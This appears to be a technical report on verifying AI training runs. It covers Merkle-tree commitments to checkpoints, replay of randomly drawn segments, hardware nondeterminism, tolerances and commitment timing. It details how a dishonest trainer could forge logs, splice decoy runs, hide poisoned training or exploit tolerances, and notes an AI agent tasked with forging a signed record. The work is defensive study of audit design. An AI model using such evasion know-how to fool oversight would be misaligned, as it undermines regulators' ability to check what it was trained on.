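Publishing the dataset root before training starts is only a partial remedy when the Trainer owns the data, because the Trainer could have invented or crafted examples before publishing it. But crafted examples work only at the step they were made for. If somebody else draws the shuffling seed after the dataset root is public, the crafted examples appear at the wrong steps and the forgery fails. The problem is smaller when training is outsourced, since Su and colleagues have the client publish the dataset root, the seeds and the data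 order before the provider begins.

The commitment also has to cover preprocessing, such as splitting text into tokens or cropping pictures, because a different program makes a different batch from the same file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves every fine-tuning step cryptographically instead of replaying a sample, but it also needs a commitment. It uses a manifest that lists the data sources and licences, hashes of the preprocessing code, the rules for excluding examples, the shuffling method, the seed policy and the optimizer settings. A public registry can record the hash of the manifest, the dataset root and the hash of the starting model before training starts.

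Akgül and colleagues build each leaf of their dataset tree from the example, its label and some information about its source, without a salt. Berghoff also omits salts and claims that the inner hashes of his tree leak nothing about the data. That is true only if nobody can guess the data. An insurer who knows a patient's whole record except for one yes-or-no result could hash both versions and see which one matches. Each leaf therefore needs a salt, which the Trainer reveals only together with the example.

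Salts make it harder for outsiders to find out whether the Trainer used a particular text. If the hashes were unsalted, a publisher could search the list for its own books, as long as the Trainer had split them up predictably. Liu and Sharma want outsiders to be able to do this, so alongside the secure hash of each batch they publish a quick hash of every short run of tokens in it. Anyone holding a passage can then check whether it was in the training data. A designer has to choose between salts and this kind of check, and salts seem more important for medical or personal data.

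### Turning the record into bytes

A hash function works on bytes, so the two sides need a rule for writing numbers, lists and weights as bytes. If two different records can produce the same bytes, the Trainer can choose between them after the draw without breaking the hash function. For example, if a batch list joins its numbers without separators, "step 1, example 23" and "step 12, example 3" both become 123. The usual remedy is to give every number a fixed width or to put each item's length in front of it. Liu and Sharma use an encoding in which different records always produce different bytes, and they label each kind of record so that a batch can't be mistaken for a checkpoint. Weights also need labels for their shape and layer, because the same 24 bytes can be a table with two rows and three columns or three rows and two columns, and two layers of the same size could be swapped.

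The opposite fault is that one record can be encoded in several ways. An honest Trainer's hashes can then fail to match because a program wrote the learning rate as 1e-3 instead of 0.001, or saved the settings in a different order. This also lets a dishonest Trainer who fails a check blame the file format and ask for another try.

A large model's weights are spread over many machines, and none of them holds a whole checkpoint. Each machine can split its share into chunks and hash them, and one machine can then combine the hashes into a small Merkle tree, whose root becomes the weights hash in the leaf. All machines have to save their weights at the same training step. The chunks should be ordered by layer name and position within the layer, not by machine number. Otherwise the same weights would hash differently if the number of machines changed, and an Inspector with a smaller cluster could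 not reproduce the hash.

Smaller chunks require more space for hashes. Berghoff considers a network of 2²⁷ weights, about 134 million, which take up 512 megabytes. He hashes them sixteen at a time, and the lowest level of hashes alone takes up another 256 megabytes. One-megabyte chunks would need only 512 hashes, or 16 kilobytes. Smaller chunks help only an Inspector who wants to look at a few weights, and a replay needs all of them.

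### How Bitcoin's tree went wrong

Merkle trees can also fail because of how they combine the leaves. The best-known examples come from Bitcoin, which puts each block's transactions into a Merkle tree. If a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, Bitcoin repeats the last one to give it a partner. A block with transactions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 therefore has the same root as one with transactions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6.

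A disclosure on the Bitcoin Development mailing list in August 2012 explained how to exploit this flaw, now called CVE-2012-2459. An attacker could take a valid block, repeat some of its transactions so that the root stayed the same, and pass on the altered block. The victim's software stored the altered block and rejected it as invalid. Because the genuine block had the same hash, the software treated it as the same block and never requested it. Gavin Andresen, a Bitcoin developer, fixed the problem by making the software reject blocks with duplicate transactions.

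The same rule in a training log would let the Trainer choose among several lists of segments to be replayed. Under Bitcoin's rule, a log with 1,001 checkpoints has the same root as logs with 1,002 to 1,008 leaves, in which the last checkpoint is repeated, and logs with 1,017 to 1,024 leaves, in which a longer stretch repeats. The Inspector needs the segment count to turn a random number into a list of segments. If the Trainer can settle that count after seeing the random number, it has sixteen lists to choose from. A log with a tenth of its segments fabricated would then survive a check of 29 randomly drawn segments more than 40% of the time, instead of 4.7%.

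The gap closes if each leaf includes its position number, because a repeated checkpoint would then carry the wrong number, or if the Trainer publishes the number of leaves with the root. The tree in RFC 9162 avoids repetition. An odd node moves up a level without a partner, so in a tree with seven leaves, the first leaf has a path of three hashes and the seventh has a path of two. The number of leaves determines the shape of the tree. The procedure for checking a path takes that number and the leaf's position as inputs, and rejects any path of the wrong length.

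Bitcoin's tree also lacks the different prefixes that RFC 9162 adds to leaves and inner nodes before hashing. An inner node's input is always two 32-byte hashes, so a 64-byte transaction can pass for one. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* lists this weakness along with the duplicates, and developers were still discussing what to do about 64-byte transactions in 2026. Newer parts of Bitcoin use different hashing rules for different parts of the tree. Adding the prefixes to a training log is much easier at the start.

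### The three links

A Trainer could fill in every field correctly and still commit to a collection of genuine segments that do not form a single run. The Inspector needs three links to rule this out.

The commitment must let the Inspector check that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with. Suppose the Trainer commits to the start and end of each segment separately. It could train honestly to the end of segment 499, then start segment 500 from quite different weights and train honestly from there. Because the jump falls between two segments, the log would pass even if the Inspector replayed all 1,000 segments. If the log contains each checkpoint only once, the end of segment 499 is also the start of segment 500. The jump then has to fall inside a segment, and replaying that segment exposes it. Separate starts and ends are also acceptable, but only if the Inspector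 compares the hashes at all 999 joins, which takes little compute. A hash chain, in which every record contains the hash of the previous one, does not replace this comparison. It fixes the order of the records but does not stop a segment from starting with weights that differ from those at the end of the previous segment.

Jia and colleagues tested such a splice by joining two genuine logs. The jump was much larger than any honest update, so their rule of checking the largest updates would catch it, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* notes. Random draws are much less likely to find a single jump. Jia and colleagues calculate that a verifier who draws as many random steps as there are epochs finds it with a probability of 1/390, because each epoch in their test had 390 steps. In the log of 1,000 segments, 29 draws would find it 2.9% of the time. The link therefore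 turns a splice that replay could not detect into a fabricated segment that it can, but only if the Inspector draws that segment by chance or has some other reason to check it.

The second link is between the first checkpoint and the declared start. Without it, a Trainer could take a finished model that it had trained on forbidden data and use it as the starting point of a short, honest run on permitted data, and every segment would replay. Jia and colleagues' verifier checks the initial state because a thief could otherwise continue training from stolen weights and present the result as a complete log. For a run that starts from scratch, the Inspector can regenerate the first weights from the declared seed. For fine-tuning, it can compare them with the published base model. The optimizer state at step 0, normally all zeros, must match as well, or the Trainer could use an invented velocity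 to make one change to the weights that did not come from training.

The third link is between the last checkpoint and the delivered model. Without it, the Trainer can do two training runs, commit to the first and deliver the model from the second. To check the link, the Inspector hashes the delivered weights and compares the result with the last leaf. Companies often change a model after training, for example by rounding the weights to fewer bits or averaging several checkpoints, which changes the hash. The Trainer then has to commit to the conversion program too, and the Inspector repeats the conversion. This should take very little computation compared with training.

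The second and third links do not depend on which segments are drawn, so the Inspector should open the first and last leaves every time. Su and colleagues build all three links into their commitment, in which neighbouring segments share endpoints. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their commitment does not yet require one continuous run that ends in the submitted model.

### Berghoff's design

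Christian Berghoff worked out most of this layout in 2020 at the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. He was concerned about poisoning, in which an attacker slips crafted examples into the training data to give the network a hidden behaviour that testing the finished network is unlikely to reveal. A commitment can establish which data went into training, so that other people can search those data for poison, but it doesn't show by itself whether the data are poisoned.

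His hash tree has five groups of contents:

1. metadata, such as the total number of steps, the number of checkpoints and the layout of the file;
2. the architecture of the network and the order in which its weights appear;
3. everything that defines a training step, including the loss function (the measure of error), the optimizer, the seeds and the other settings;
4. the size of the dataset, with the number and hash of every example;
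5. for each checkpoint, its step number, its weights and any momentum or Adam averages, the list of examples used before the next checkpoint, and the state of the random-number generator if the seed and step number do not determine it.

Each group has its own hash, and the root is the hash of all five together. The checkpoints in the fifth group form a binary tree, which gives the shortest proofs when the Inspector opens only some of them. Inside a single checkpoint, Berghoff prefers nodes with many children because they save storage and the Inspector needs all the weights anyway.

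The Trainer then signs the root with its key, so nobody else can replace the root and the Trainer cannot later deny signing it. Berghoff requires a trustworthy way to know whose key it is. The Trainer can still sign two different roots. The Inspector first verifies the signature and the general information. Before replaying each randomly drawn transition (Berghoff's term for a segment), it also checks the examples against their stored hashes.

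The tree contains each checkpoint once, so the design has the first of the three links. Berghoff's list of checks for a partial inspection omits the other two, so an Inspector would have to add comparisons with the declared start and the delivered network. The tree also has no salts or run identifier.

For storage, Berghoff allows one gigabyte per checkpoint of his 134-million-weight network, half for weights and at most half for hashes, and twice as much if the optimizer keeps its own averages. With 2,500 transitions that is about 2.5 or 5 terabytes. (The doubling fits plain momentum. Adam keeps two averages for every weight, so its checkpoints are three times as large as the weights alone.)

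In Berghoff's example of five falsified transitions out of 2,500, the Inspector checks v = √m of the m transitions and the attacker falsifies a tenth as many, a = v/10. The attacker's chance of escaping is close to

p ≈ e^(−av/m)

which gives 0.9048, against an exact value of 0.9038. With these rules av/m is 0.1 for every m, so a longer log does not improve the Inspector's chances. To catch five falsified transitions 95% of the time, it would have to check about 1,126 of the 2,500, or 45% of the run. Berghoff points out that an attacker who falsifies very few transitions can use only a little poisoned data, which may be too little to work.

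This reassurance fails if the attacker lies about the number of steps. Suppose each of the 2,500 transitions should have 50 steps, 125,000 in all. The attacker trains for another 12,500 steps on poisoned data between two neighbouring checkpoints, and its leaf for that transition lists 50 ordinary steps. The root commits the attacker to this false number, but the Inspector can discover the lie only by replaying that transition. If the attacker had spread the extra steps over 250 transitions, 50 draws would have missed them all only about 0.5% of the time. With all of them in one transition, 50 draws miss it 98% of the time. The formula depends on the share of transitions that are falsified, which may be tiny even when the share of undeclared training is large.

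Berghoff's remedy, a draw that favours unusual-looking transitions, fails if the attacker spreads the change over neighbouring checkpoints. Spreading it over five transitions lowers the attacker's chance of escaping detection only from 98% to 90%, the figure in Berghoff's example.

The chip accounting that Baker and colleagues describe could help here, because the 12,500 hidden steps add a tenth to the run's computation. If the accounts are accurate enough to show a surplus of that size, the attacker has to save the same amount elsewhere. It could skip 250 honest transitions and invent their results, but those make up a tenth of the log, so 50 random draws would almost certainly include at least one of them.

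## Do hash commitments still work when a replay does not give identical numbers?

Suppose the Trainer was honest and the Inspector replays segment 200 on a different model of graphics chip. Nearly all the final weights match the committed checkpoint, but a few differ in the seventh digit. Changing even one bit of the input to a hash changes about half the bits of the digest, so the Inspector's digest won't match the committed one. Comparing digests therefore can't distinguish an almost identical checkpoint from an invented one.

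The commitment still prevents the Trainer from swapping the checkpoint for another. But the Inspector can no longer judge a replay by comparing hashes. It has to either make the replay reproduce every bit, or compare the replayed weights with the committed ones and decide how much difference to allow.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Addition with rounding is therefore not associative.

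The same happens in FP32, a common format that stores each number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) includes an example where adding 10.02, 13.1628… and 0.2 in that order gives 23.3828144, but adding 0.2 before 13.1628… gives 23.3828125.

A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and chips with different numbers of cores split it differently. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, the same seed and every deterministic setting switched on. Runs on the same type of chip could match exactly, but weights from different types drifted further apart as training went on.

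Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several causes besides the order of additions. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Each maker also has its own random-number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on different makers' chips.

Repeating a computation on the same machine may give different numbers. According to Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, threads sometimes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and the software may choose between versions of an operation by timing them. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two also changes the order of the sums. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism, getting the same bits every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting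 the same bits on different hardware.

### Comparing hashes or comparing weights

If replays are exact, the Trainer opens only the starting checkpoint and the other inputs. The Inspector runs the segment, hashes the resulting weights and optimizer state, and puts these hashes into the next leaf along with the other fields. The segment passes if the Merkle path from that leaf leads to the published root.

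The Trainer never has to send the ending checkpoint. For a model with 8 billion weights in FP32, trained with Adam, a checkpoint takes up 96 gigabytes, so not sending it would save about 2.8 terabytes over 29 draws. The Trainer can also delete most of its checkpoints, because it can recompute a missing one and get the same hash. Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for each of their 80,957 training steps but a full checkpoint only every 100 steps. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up 2.6 megabytes.

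Without exact replay, the Trainer must keep and open the checkpoints at both ends of the segment. The segment passes if the Inspector's result is within a set tolerance of the committed end checkpoint. The hash still proves that the Trainer chose this checkpoint before the draw, but whether the replay matches now depends on the tolerance.

### Rounding logs

Rounding the weights to fewer digits before hashing usually fails to make the hashes match, because some values lie close to a rounding boundary. If the Trainer's chip computes 2.4999 and the Inspector's computes 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The hashes match only if every weight rounds to the same value on both chips. If each weight has a one in 100,000 chance of rounding differently, a network of 300,000 weights would match only about 5% of the time.

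Srivastava and colleagues have the Trainer record which way it rounded. Both sides compute in FP64, which keeps about sixteen digits, and round to FP32 after each layer. In the example above, the Trainer would log "down", so the Inspector would also take 2. Recording a direction for every value would cause errors. If the Trainer gets 2.9999 and the Inspector gets 3.0001, both would normally round to 3, but if the Trainer logged "up", the Inspector would round up to 4. The Trainer therefore records a direction only for values well away from any number that FP32 can represent, and logs "ignore" for the rest.

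With this method, the Inspector reproduced the Trainer's weights exactly for every pairing of an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million weights) and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (a language model with 117 million).

After compression, the logs took up 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2, so the whole ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would need some 7.5 terabytes. The Inspector would use almost none of this data, because it had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded more coarsely, at a setting of 27 bits instead of 32, the Inspector needed no corrections.

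The rounding log is an input to the replay, like the batch list, so the Trainer has to commit to it before the draw. Otherwise, after the draw, the Trainer could write a log for each drawn segment that steers the replay towards the committed end checkpoint. Including a hash of each segment's log in the leaf prevents this.

The Trainer can still choose its roundings before it commits. If n values in a run lie near a rounding boundary, it can pick among as many as 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives it little power, because all of these models come from the declared data and settings, and they differ less than models trained on the same data in another order. Their argument assumes that the Inspector copies only roundings of values near a boundary. The correction rule, as they define it, does not check this, so the Inspector should check that each corrected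 value is near a boundary and reject the log if any is not.

### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the cause of the differences instead of recording their effects. Its software library, RepOps, performs additions in the same order on every chip. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the chip compute the entries in any order and in parallel, but adds the terms of each entry one after another.

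They object to rounding logs because nothing guarantees that the differences between chips stay within the extra digits, and because computing in higher precision works against the trend towards cheaper, low-precision training. Their own first version was also limited, since it supported only FP32 and ran on a single GPU, while large models train on many.

Exact replay also lets a referee settle disputes with little computation. If the Trainer contests a failed replay, both sides can publish hashes of their intermediate states, and the referee can find the first step where the hashes differ. In Arun and colleagues' protocol, the referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within that step, such as a single matrix multiplication, and runs only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Without exact replay, the two sides' hashes would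 differ almost from the start, even if both sides were honest.

Later work has extended exact replay to larger systems. Donaghy and colleagues, whose company Gensyn also built RepOps, trained a language model on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) with 48 GPUs. They fixed the order in which the GPUs combine their results and made the order of the data independent of the number of machines. One device can therefore replay any step by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in sequence. An ordinary step took 28 seconds on the cluster, so a single GPU of the same type might need about 20 minutes to replay it.

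Adding numbers in a fixed order may not be enough to make chips from different makers agree, because they round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid this by using sums that need no rounding. In a 4-bit format each number can take only a few values, so the products are whole multiples of a small unit. FP32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so a total that stays below about 16.8 million units is the same in any order. In their tests, 99.2% of the matrix results met this kind of condition. CertiSum uses a slower, exact method to recompute results that it cannot certify.

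| Work | Model and hardware | Training time compared with the usual method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 and 117 million weights, three types of Nvidia GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion weights, one Nvidia GPU | 1.7 times on an A100, 4.7 times on a smaller T4 |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights, 48 Nvidia GPUs, replay on Nvidia or Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times, before hashing |
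| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 to 14 billion weights on AMD GPUs, with 200 steps of an 8-billion model matched on Nvidia | 1.1 to 1.6 times for larger inputs |

The figures have different baselines. Rhyner and colleagues compare their method with ordinary 4-bit training, which is already fast, while the 5.2 to 6.8 times figure is relative to well-optimised 16-bit training. Hashing the full state took Donaghy and colleagues another six seconds per step, because their software first copied the state from the GPUs to the main processor. They expect hashing on the GPUs to remove nearly all of this delay.

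Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps of models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched its sealed record exactly. They compared accuracy on two models, and the deterministic arithmetic changed it by at most 0.011 percentage points.

### Can a whole training system stay exact?

Critics of exact replay made a broader objection in 2026, that it fails unless the training framework, mathematical libraries, communication between chips, compiler, custom routines and data pipeline are all deterministic. Chip makers keep much of this software closed, so trainers cannot fix it themselves, and an update to any part may change the results without warning. Anyone who demands exact replay would have to freeze the whole system or keep testing it, and the burden would fall on honest trainers as well as cheats. Some might move their work to hardware that nobody inspects.

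Supporters reply that companies already want determinism for their own purposes. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs, small differences between the software that generates the outputs and the software that trains on them can disturb training. *DASH* (2026), a paper on faster deterministic training, describes determinism as an increasingly standard practice in industry, but says it may cut throughput by up to 37.9%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exactness for large models a tractable engineering problem. Its main evidence is from running trained models, where further engineering reduced one method's throughput loss from about 61.5% to 34%.

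Freezing the system is also less of a burden than it sounds. The Trainer can commit to its software versions along with its code, and needs to preserve them only until the inspection ends.

The reply is convincing if the Inspector can use the same chips, the same software and the same division of work among the chips. Rhyner and colleagues list a deterministic version of Megatron Core, a widely used training system, that adds only 2% to the training time, but its results change if any of these conditions changes. An Inspector that borrows the Trainer's cluster to meet these conditions has to trust that cluster. For an Inspector with different hardware, the evidence so far is one complete run of a small model at several times the normal cost, and short runs of larger models.

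Under exact comparison, accidental errors also cause failures. If a faulty memory chip flips one bit during training, the log fails the replay just as a fabricated one would. The Inspector can then ask the Trainer to open the commitment to the segment's final checkpoint and see whether it differs from the replayed one by one bit or is a different model. Trainers can find some of these faults themselves. Donaghy and colleagues, for example, restarted their run several times from earlier checkpoints and compared the hashes of the repeated steps.

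### What a tolerance gives away

An Inspector who cannot replay exactly needs a measure of distance. Let w be the committed start of a segment, w′ its committed end and ŵ the end that the Inspector reaches. A useful relative error is

e = ‖w′ − ŵ‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The error is the size of the disagreement as a share of the distance that the replay moved. The segment passes if e is at most a tolerance δ.

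Dividing by the length of the weights instead would be a mistake, because a segment late in training might move the weights by only 0.1% of their length. With a tolerance of 1% of that length, the Trainer could skip the segment, log the same checkpoint twice and pass. The formula above gives a repeated checkpoint an error of exactly 1.

Even so, the Trainer can save some work. If the 50 steps of a segment all move the weights equally far in the same direction, a Trainer that stops after 35 has an error of 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues measured tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, so on some networks the Trainer may be able to skip a considerable share of the steps.

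The Trainer can also use the tolerance to steer the weights. Before committing, it computes each segment honestly, adds a small change that keeps e below δ, and continues training from the altered weights. Each replay starts from a committed checkpoint, so the Inspector sees only the change made in that segment, not the total. All the segments pass, no matter how many the Inspector draws or how unpredictable the draw is.

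Suppose the log has 1,000 segments of similar size and the Trainer shifts each one by 1% of its update. If all the shifts point the same way and later training does not undo them, they add up to ten segments' worth of movement. Rounding errors of the same size in unrelated directions would add up to about a third of one segment's movement, because they mostly cancel. The formula for p does not account for this difference, because it depends on the number of fabricated segments, which is zero under the Inspector's rule.

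Later training may well undo such small pushes to the weights, and it is unclear how much a Trainer could do with them. But Srivastava and colleagues, citing earlier attacks, conclude that forgers can exploit the allowance for hardware differences in checks that compare weights, including Jia and colleagues' Proof-of-Learning.

The Inspector can leave the Trainer less room to hide changes by replaying some segments on several chips and setting the tolerance from the measured noise, rather than guessing a generous one. Shorter segments also help because small differences have less time to grow. The Inspector might also average the errors from all its replays. Over 29 draws, this shrinks unrelated errors by a factor of about 5.4 but leaves a steady push by the Trainer the same size. A Trainer that varies its pushes could weaken this test, and none of these measures is as certain as a hash.

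### Committing to a projection of the weights

Liu and Sharma avoid the problem of different hardware by running the replay on the Trainer's own chips, immediately after the step. Their system also takes a small numerical fingerprint of the weights at every step, which uses far fewer resources than hashing or storing all of them.

For each weight matrix W, the fingerprint is the projection WQ, where Q is a fixed, narrower matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. As a toy example, if a row of W has four weights and Q has the single column (½, ½, ½, ½), the projection of that row is half the sum of its weights. Raising one weight by 0.1 raises the projection by 0.05, so a small change in the weights makes a small change in the projection, unlike in a hash. But raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 leaves the projection unchanged.

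Liu and Sharma prove that such hidden changes cannot be very sparse. If Q has l columns, a change that leaves a row's projection the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. In the toy example, l is 1, so hiding a change means altering at least two weights.

The system also replays about 1% of the steps. It picks them by hashing each step's record after the Trainer submits it. A replayed step must match the committed projection and the full optimizer state. The system also compares one randomly chosen weight to catch changes that the projection misses. If such a change alters a share s of all the weights in one step, the chance of finding it is 0.01 × s. A change to every weight would therefore escape 99% of the time if the Trainer made it only once.

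A change spread over many steps is easier to catch. If inspectors replay 1% of steps, a Trainer that uses undeclared data in 299 steps escapes detection about 5% of the time, provided that replaying any of those steps exposes it. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, the system caught substituted, added and removed training data at close to the predicted rates.

The overhead is low. For a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs, a step took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times the memory. Exact replay on different hardware has so far added far more overhead.

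Since Q is public, a Trainer could look for harmful changes that the projection misses. Liu and Sharma tried this on the 100-million-weight model. After honest training, an optimizer changed the weights to alter the model's behaviour on one set of short texts while preserving it on another, with a penalty for any change in the projection. They also restricted its updates to directions that should leave the projection unchanged. The threshold for detection was a difference of about one part in 100,000, or formally

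|S − S₀| > 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |S₀|

where S₀ is the committed value and S the value after tampering. Every result they plotted crossed it, and reducing the change in the projection made it harder to alter the target behaviour without damaging the rest.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. In exact arithmetic, an update restricted to the hidden directions would not change the projection, so the detections in that test presumably come from rounding. A Trainer that handled rounding more carefully might be detected less often. The security proof assumes exact arithmetic, so only the experiments address rounding. The experiments compare projections numerically, within a tolerance, but the algorithm's final step is to hash the projection. A verifier on different hardware could compute a slightly different projection and so get a different hash.

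The larger assumption is still that the Trainer cannot forge or alter the obfuscated program, which is scrambled so that its workings and secret keys are hard to extract. This program signs the records, and the outside verifier checks the signatures without recomputing any steps. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent running the Kimi K3 model eight hours to produce a valid but false record, and it failed. They do not claim that this test amounts to a professional security audit. A stronger version would replace the obfuscated program with cryptographic proofs, but the overhead figures are for the obfuscated program. The obfuscated program may be secure enough for a public leaderboard of research models. A state with skilled engineers and physical control of the machines would be a much harder opponent, and an Inspector facing one has good reason to replay the segments itself.

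## Should the trainer commit during the run or at the end?

The Trainer must commit before the random draw that picks which segments to replay, but it can do so during the run or at the end. In Su and colleagues' protocol, the Trainer keeps the states at the segment boundaries on its own disks and posts two roots after the last step, one for the delivered model and one for the ordered list of states. The protocol hashes both roots together with a public random value that appears afterwards to pick the segments. Alternatively, the Trainer can make a rolling commitment, publishing a root for each finished piece of the log while training continues, perhaps once a day or once per epoch.

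Committing at the end is simpler. The Trainer publishes a single root, its cluster needs no outside connection during the run, and the Inspector can do all the replays together. A late root also stops the Trainer from editing its log after the draw just as well as an early one does, but it doesn't limit what the Trainer does to the log before committing.

### Time to prepare a false log

If the Trainer posts a single root after a 90-day run, it has those 90 days, plus any delay before posting, to work on a false log. Choi and colleagues point out that Proof-of-Learning only has to stop forgers who use less computing power than the original run took, while a developer hiding banned data may be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore want it to be infeasible, even for a Trainer with a lot of time, to find a second dataset that would produce the same weights in an honest training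 run.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days, partly on banned data. It then trains a decoy on the same chips for another 90 days, using only permitted data, and logs every segment of the decoy run. In the last of the 1,000 segments, the log jumps from the decoy's weights to the first model's. The log starts from the declared seed, has no gaps and ends with the delivered model. Only one segment is fabricated, so inspectors who replay 29 segments chosen at random miss it 97.1% of the time.

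Choi and colleagues simulated a splice like this with GPT-2 by switching to a second run after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumped at the seam. Their memory test also found no trace of the earlier segments' data in the model after the seam, although such traces normally fade slowly. A forger can hide the jump by inserting invented checkpoints on the straight line between the two models, and when the points were chosen carefully, the validation loss looked normal. The memory test still exposed those checkpoints using 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues note that the forger could try to fix this by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the declared data, though that would move the weights further and might be detectable.

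Rolling commitments make the decoy harder to arrange. If the company must publish a root every day, the decoy has to run alongside the real training, because its checkpoints go into the daily roots. The company then needs twice as many chips or has to give each run half of them, and the chip accounting that Baker and colleagues describe might reveal either. The company also has to plan the deception from the first day. If it learns on day 60 that its data contained banned text, it cannot replace the checkpoints it committed to on days 1 to 59.

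The benefit of committing during the run depends on who chose the inputs. In Su and colleagues' protocol, the client fixes them before the provider begins, so a root committed at the end is probably good enough. A developer that owns its data and picks its own seeds has much more to gain from extra time before committing.

### Showing when a checkpoint was made

The Inspector needs to know when the Trainer made each root, and in particular that it did not make them all months earlier. This requires evidence of both the earliest and the latest date the Trainer could have made each one.

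A timestamp on a commitment shows the latest time at which it could have been made. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes an internet standard for services that help prove data existed before a particular time. The Trainer sends the service a digest rather than the weights, and the service returns a signed statement containing the digest and the time. The standard allows an organisation to run such a service for its own internal use, but an Inspector should not accept one that the Trainer runs, since the Trainer could set its clock. A simpler option is for the Trainer to deposit the root with the Inspector, who can trust its own clock and give the Trainer a signed receipt.

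The earliest time the Trainer could have made a leaf can be established with a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes unpredictable values at set times. The Trainer puts the latest value into each leaf, next to the run identifier. Nobody could have known Tuesday's value on Monday, so the Trainer must have hashed a leaf containing it on Tuesday or later. If the Inspector receives the root on Wednesday morning, the Trainer made the leaf within about a day before that.

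Hashing a beacon value into a leaf shows that the leaf was made after the value was published, but not that the weights were. The Trainer could hash weights from January with a beacon value from March. To date the weights as well, the beacon value has to affect the training, and a convenient way to do this is to have it determine the order of the batches. Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset and a 32-bit number, which the Trainer picks so that it can run several experiments. This lets the Trainer choose from about 4.3 billion data orders. Replacing the Trainer's number with a beacon value published after the dataset root would leave only one possible order.

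Choi and colleagues also cover runs in which the data arrive in instalments, with a new seed for each instalment. A Trainer could use the same method with a fresh beacon value every day, even if the dataset stayed the same. Wednesday's batch order would then be unknown until Wednesday's value was released, so any segment that used that order must have been computed afterwards. If the Trainer passed off old weights as Wednesday's, the segment would not replay, and it would count as fabricated in the formula for p.

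With fresh seeds, the Trainer can't prepare batches more than a day ahead, and if the beacon goes down, the run has to wait or use a fallback both sides agreed on beforehand. Su and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping outside randomness out of the training. A one-day bracket also doesn't show how much computation happened that day, so a company with spare chips could still run a decoy alongside the real model.

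Liu and Sharma commit more often than anyone else here. Each training step gets its own signed record, linked by a hash to the previous one, and the first record carries a timestamp. The Trainer's software streams the records to the verifier's website as it makes them and does not store them. The program that signs them uses each signing key for one record and then derives the next key from it, so someone who steals the current key cannot re-sign earlier records. This works because the keys are inside the obfuscated program, whereas a Trainer that held its own keys could keep copies of the old ones. Streaming is more important in that case, because the verifier already has the earlier records and would notice a different version.

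### One root per epoch

Nguyen and colleagues use rolling commitments mainly to save storage. The scientist saves each segment's starting state, batch list and final weights. At the end of each epoch, the scientist builds a Merkle tree over that epoch's segments and records the root on a ledger. The hash of the ledger's next block, which did not exist when the scientist committed, determines which segments the verifier will check. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the others, so the disk holds at most one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments selected so far.

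For networks with about 300,000 weights and ten draws, the peak storage was:

| Network | Segments in the run | Keeping every checkpoint | One root per epoch | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple classifier for physics data | about 664 | 2,312 MB | 140 MB | 17 times |
| Digit autoencoder | about 199 | 697 MB | 74 MB | 9 times |
| Image classifier | 83 | 292 MB | 60 MB | 5 times |

Each of the three 25-epoch runs needs more than a 25th of the space because the scientist has to keep the ten drawn segments. For the image classifier, these take up about 48 of the 60 megabytes. The number of draws stays the same as the log gets longer, so the saving grows with the length of the log.

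Committing during the run would also save storage for large models. With 96 gigabytes per checkpoint, a log of 1,000 segments takes up 96 terabytes. If the Trainer published a root after every 20 segments, it would need about 2 terabytes for the current 20 segments and 5.6 terabytes for the checkpoints at both ends of 29 drawn segments. Together, that is roughly a thirteenth of the full log. The Trainer could free most of that space by handing the drawn segments to the Inspector immediately.

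Once the Trainer deletes its checkpoints, it usually can't open them if the Inspector later becomes suspicious or wants more draws because the Trainer has had several attempts. Only a Trainer with exact replay can recompute the missing checkpoints and show that they match their hashes. Early draws do help honest Trainers, since a bug that would make replays fail can be found in the third epoch instead of after the last.

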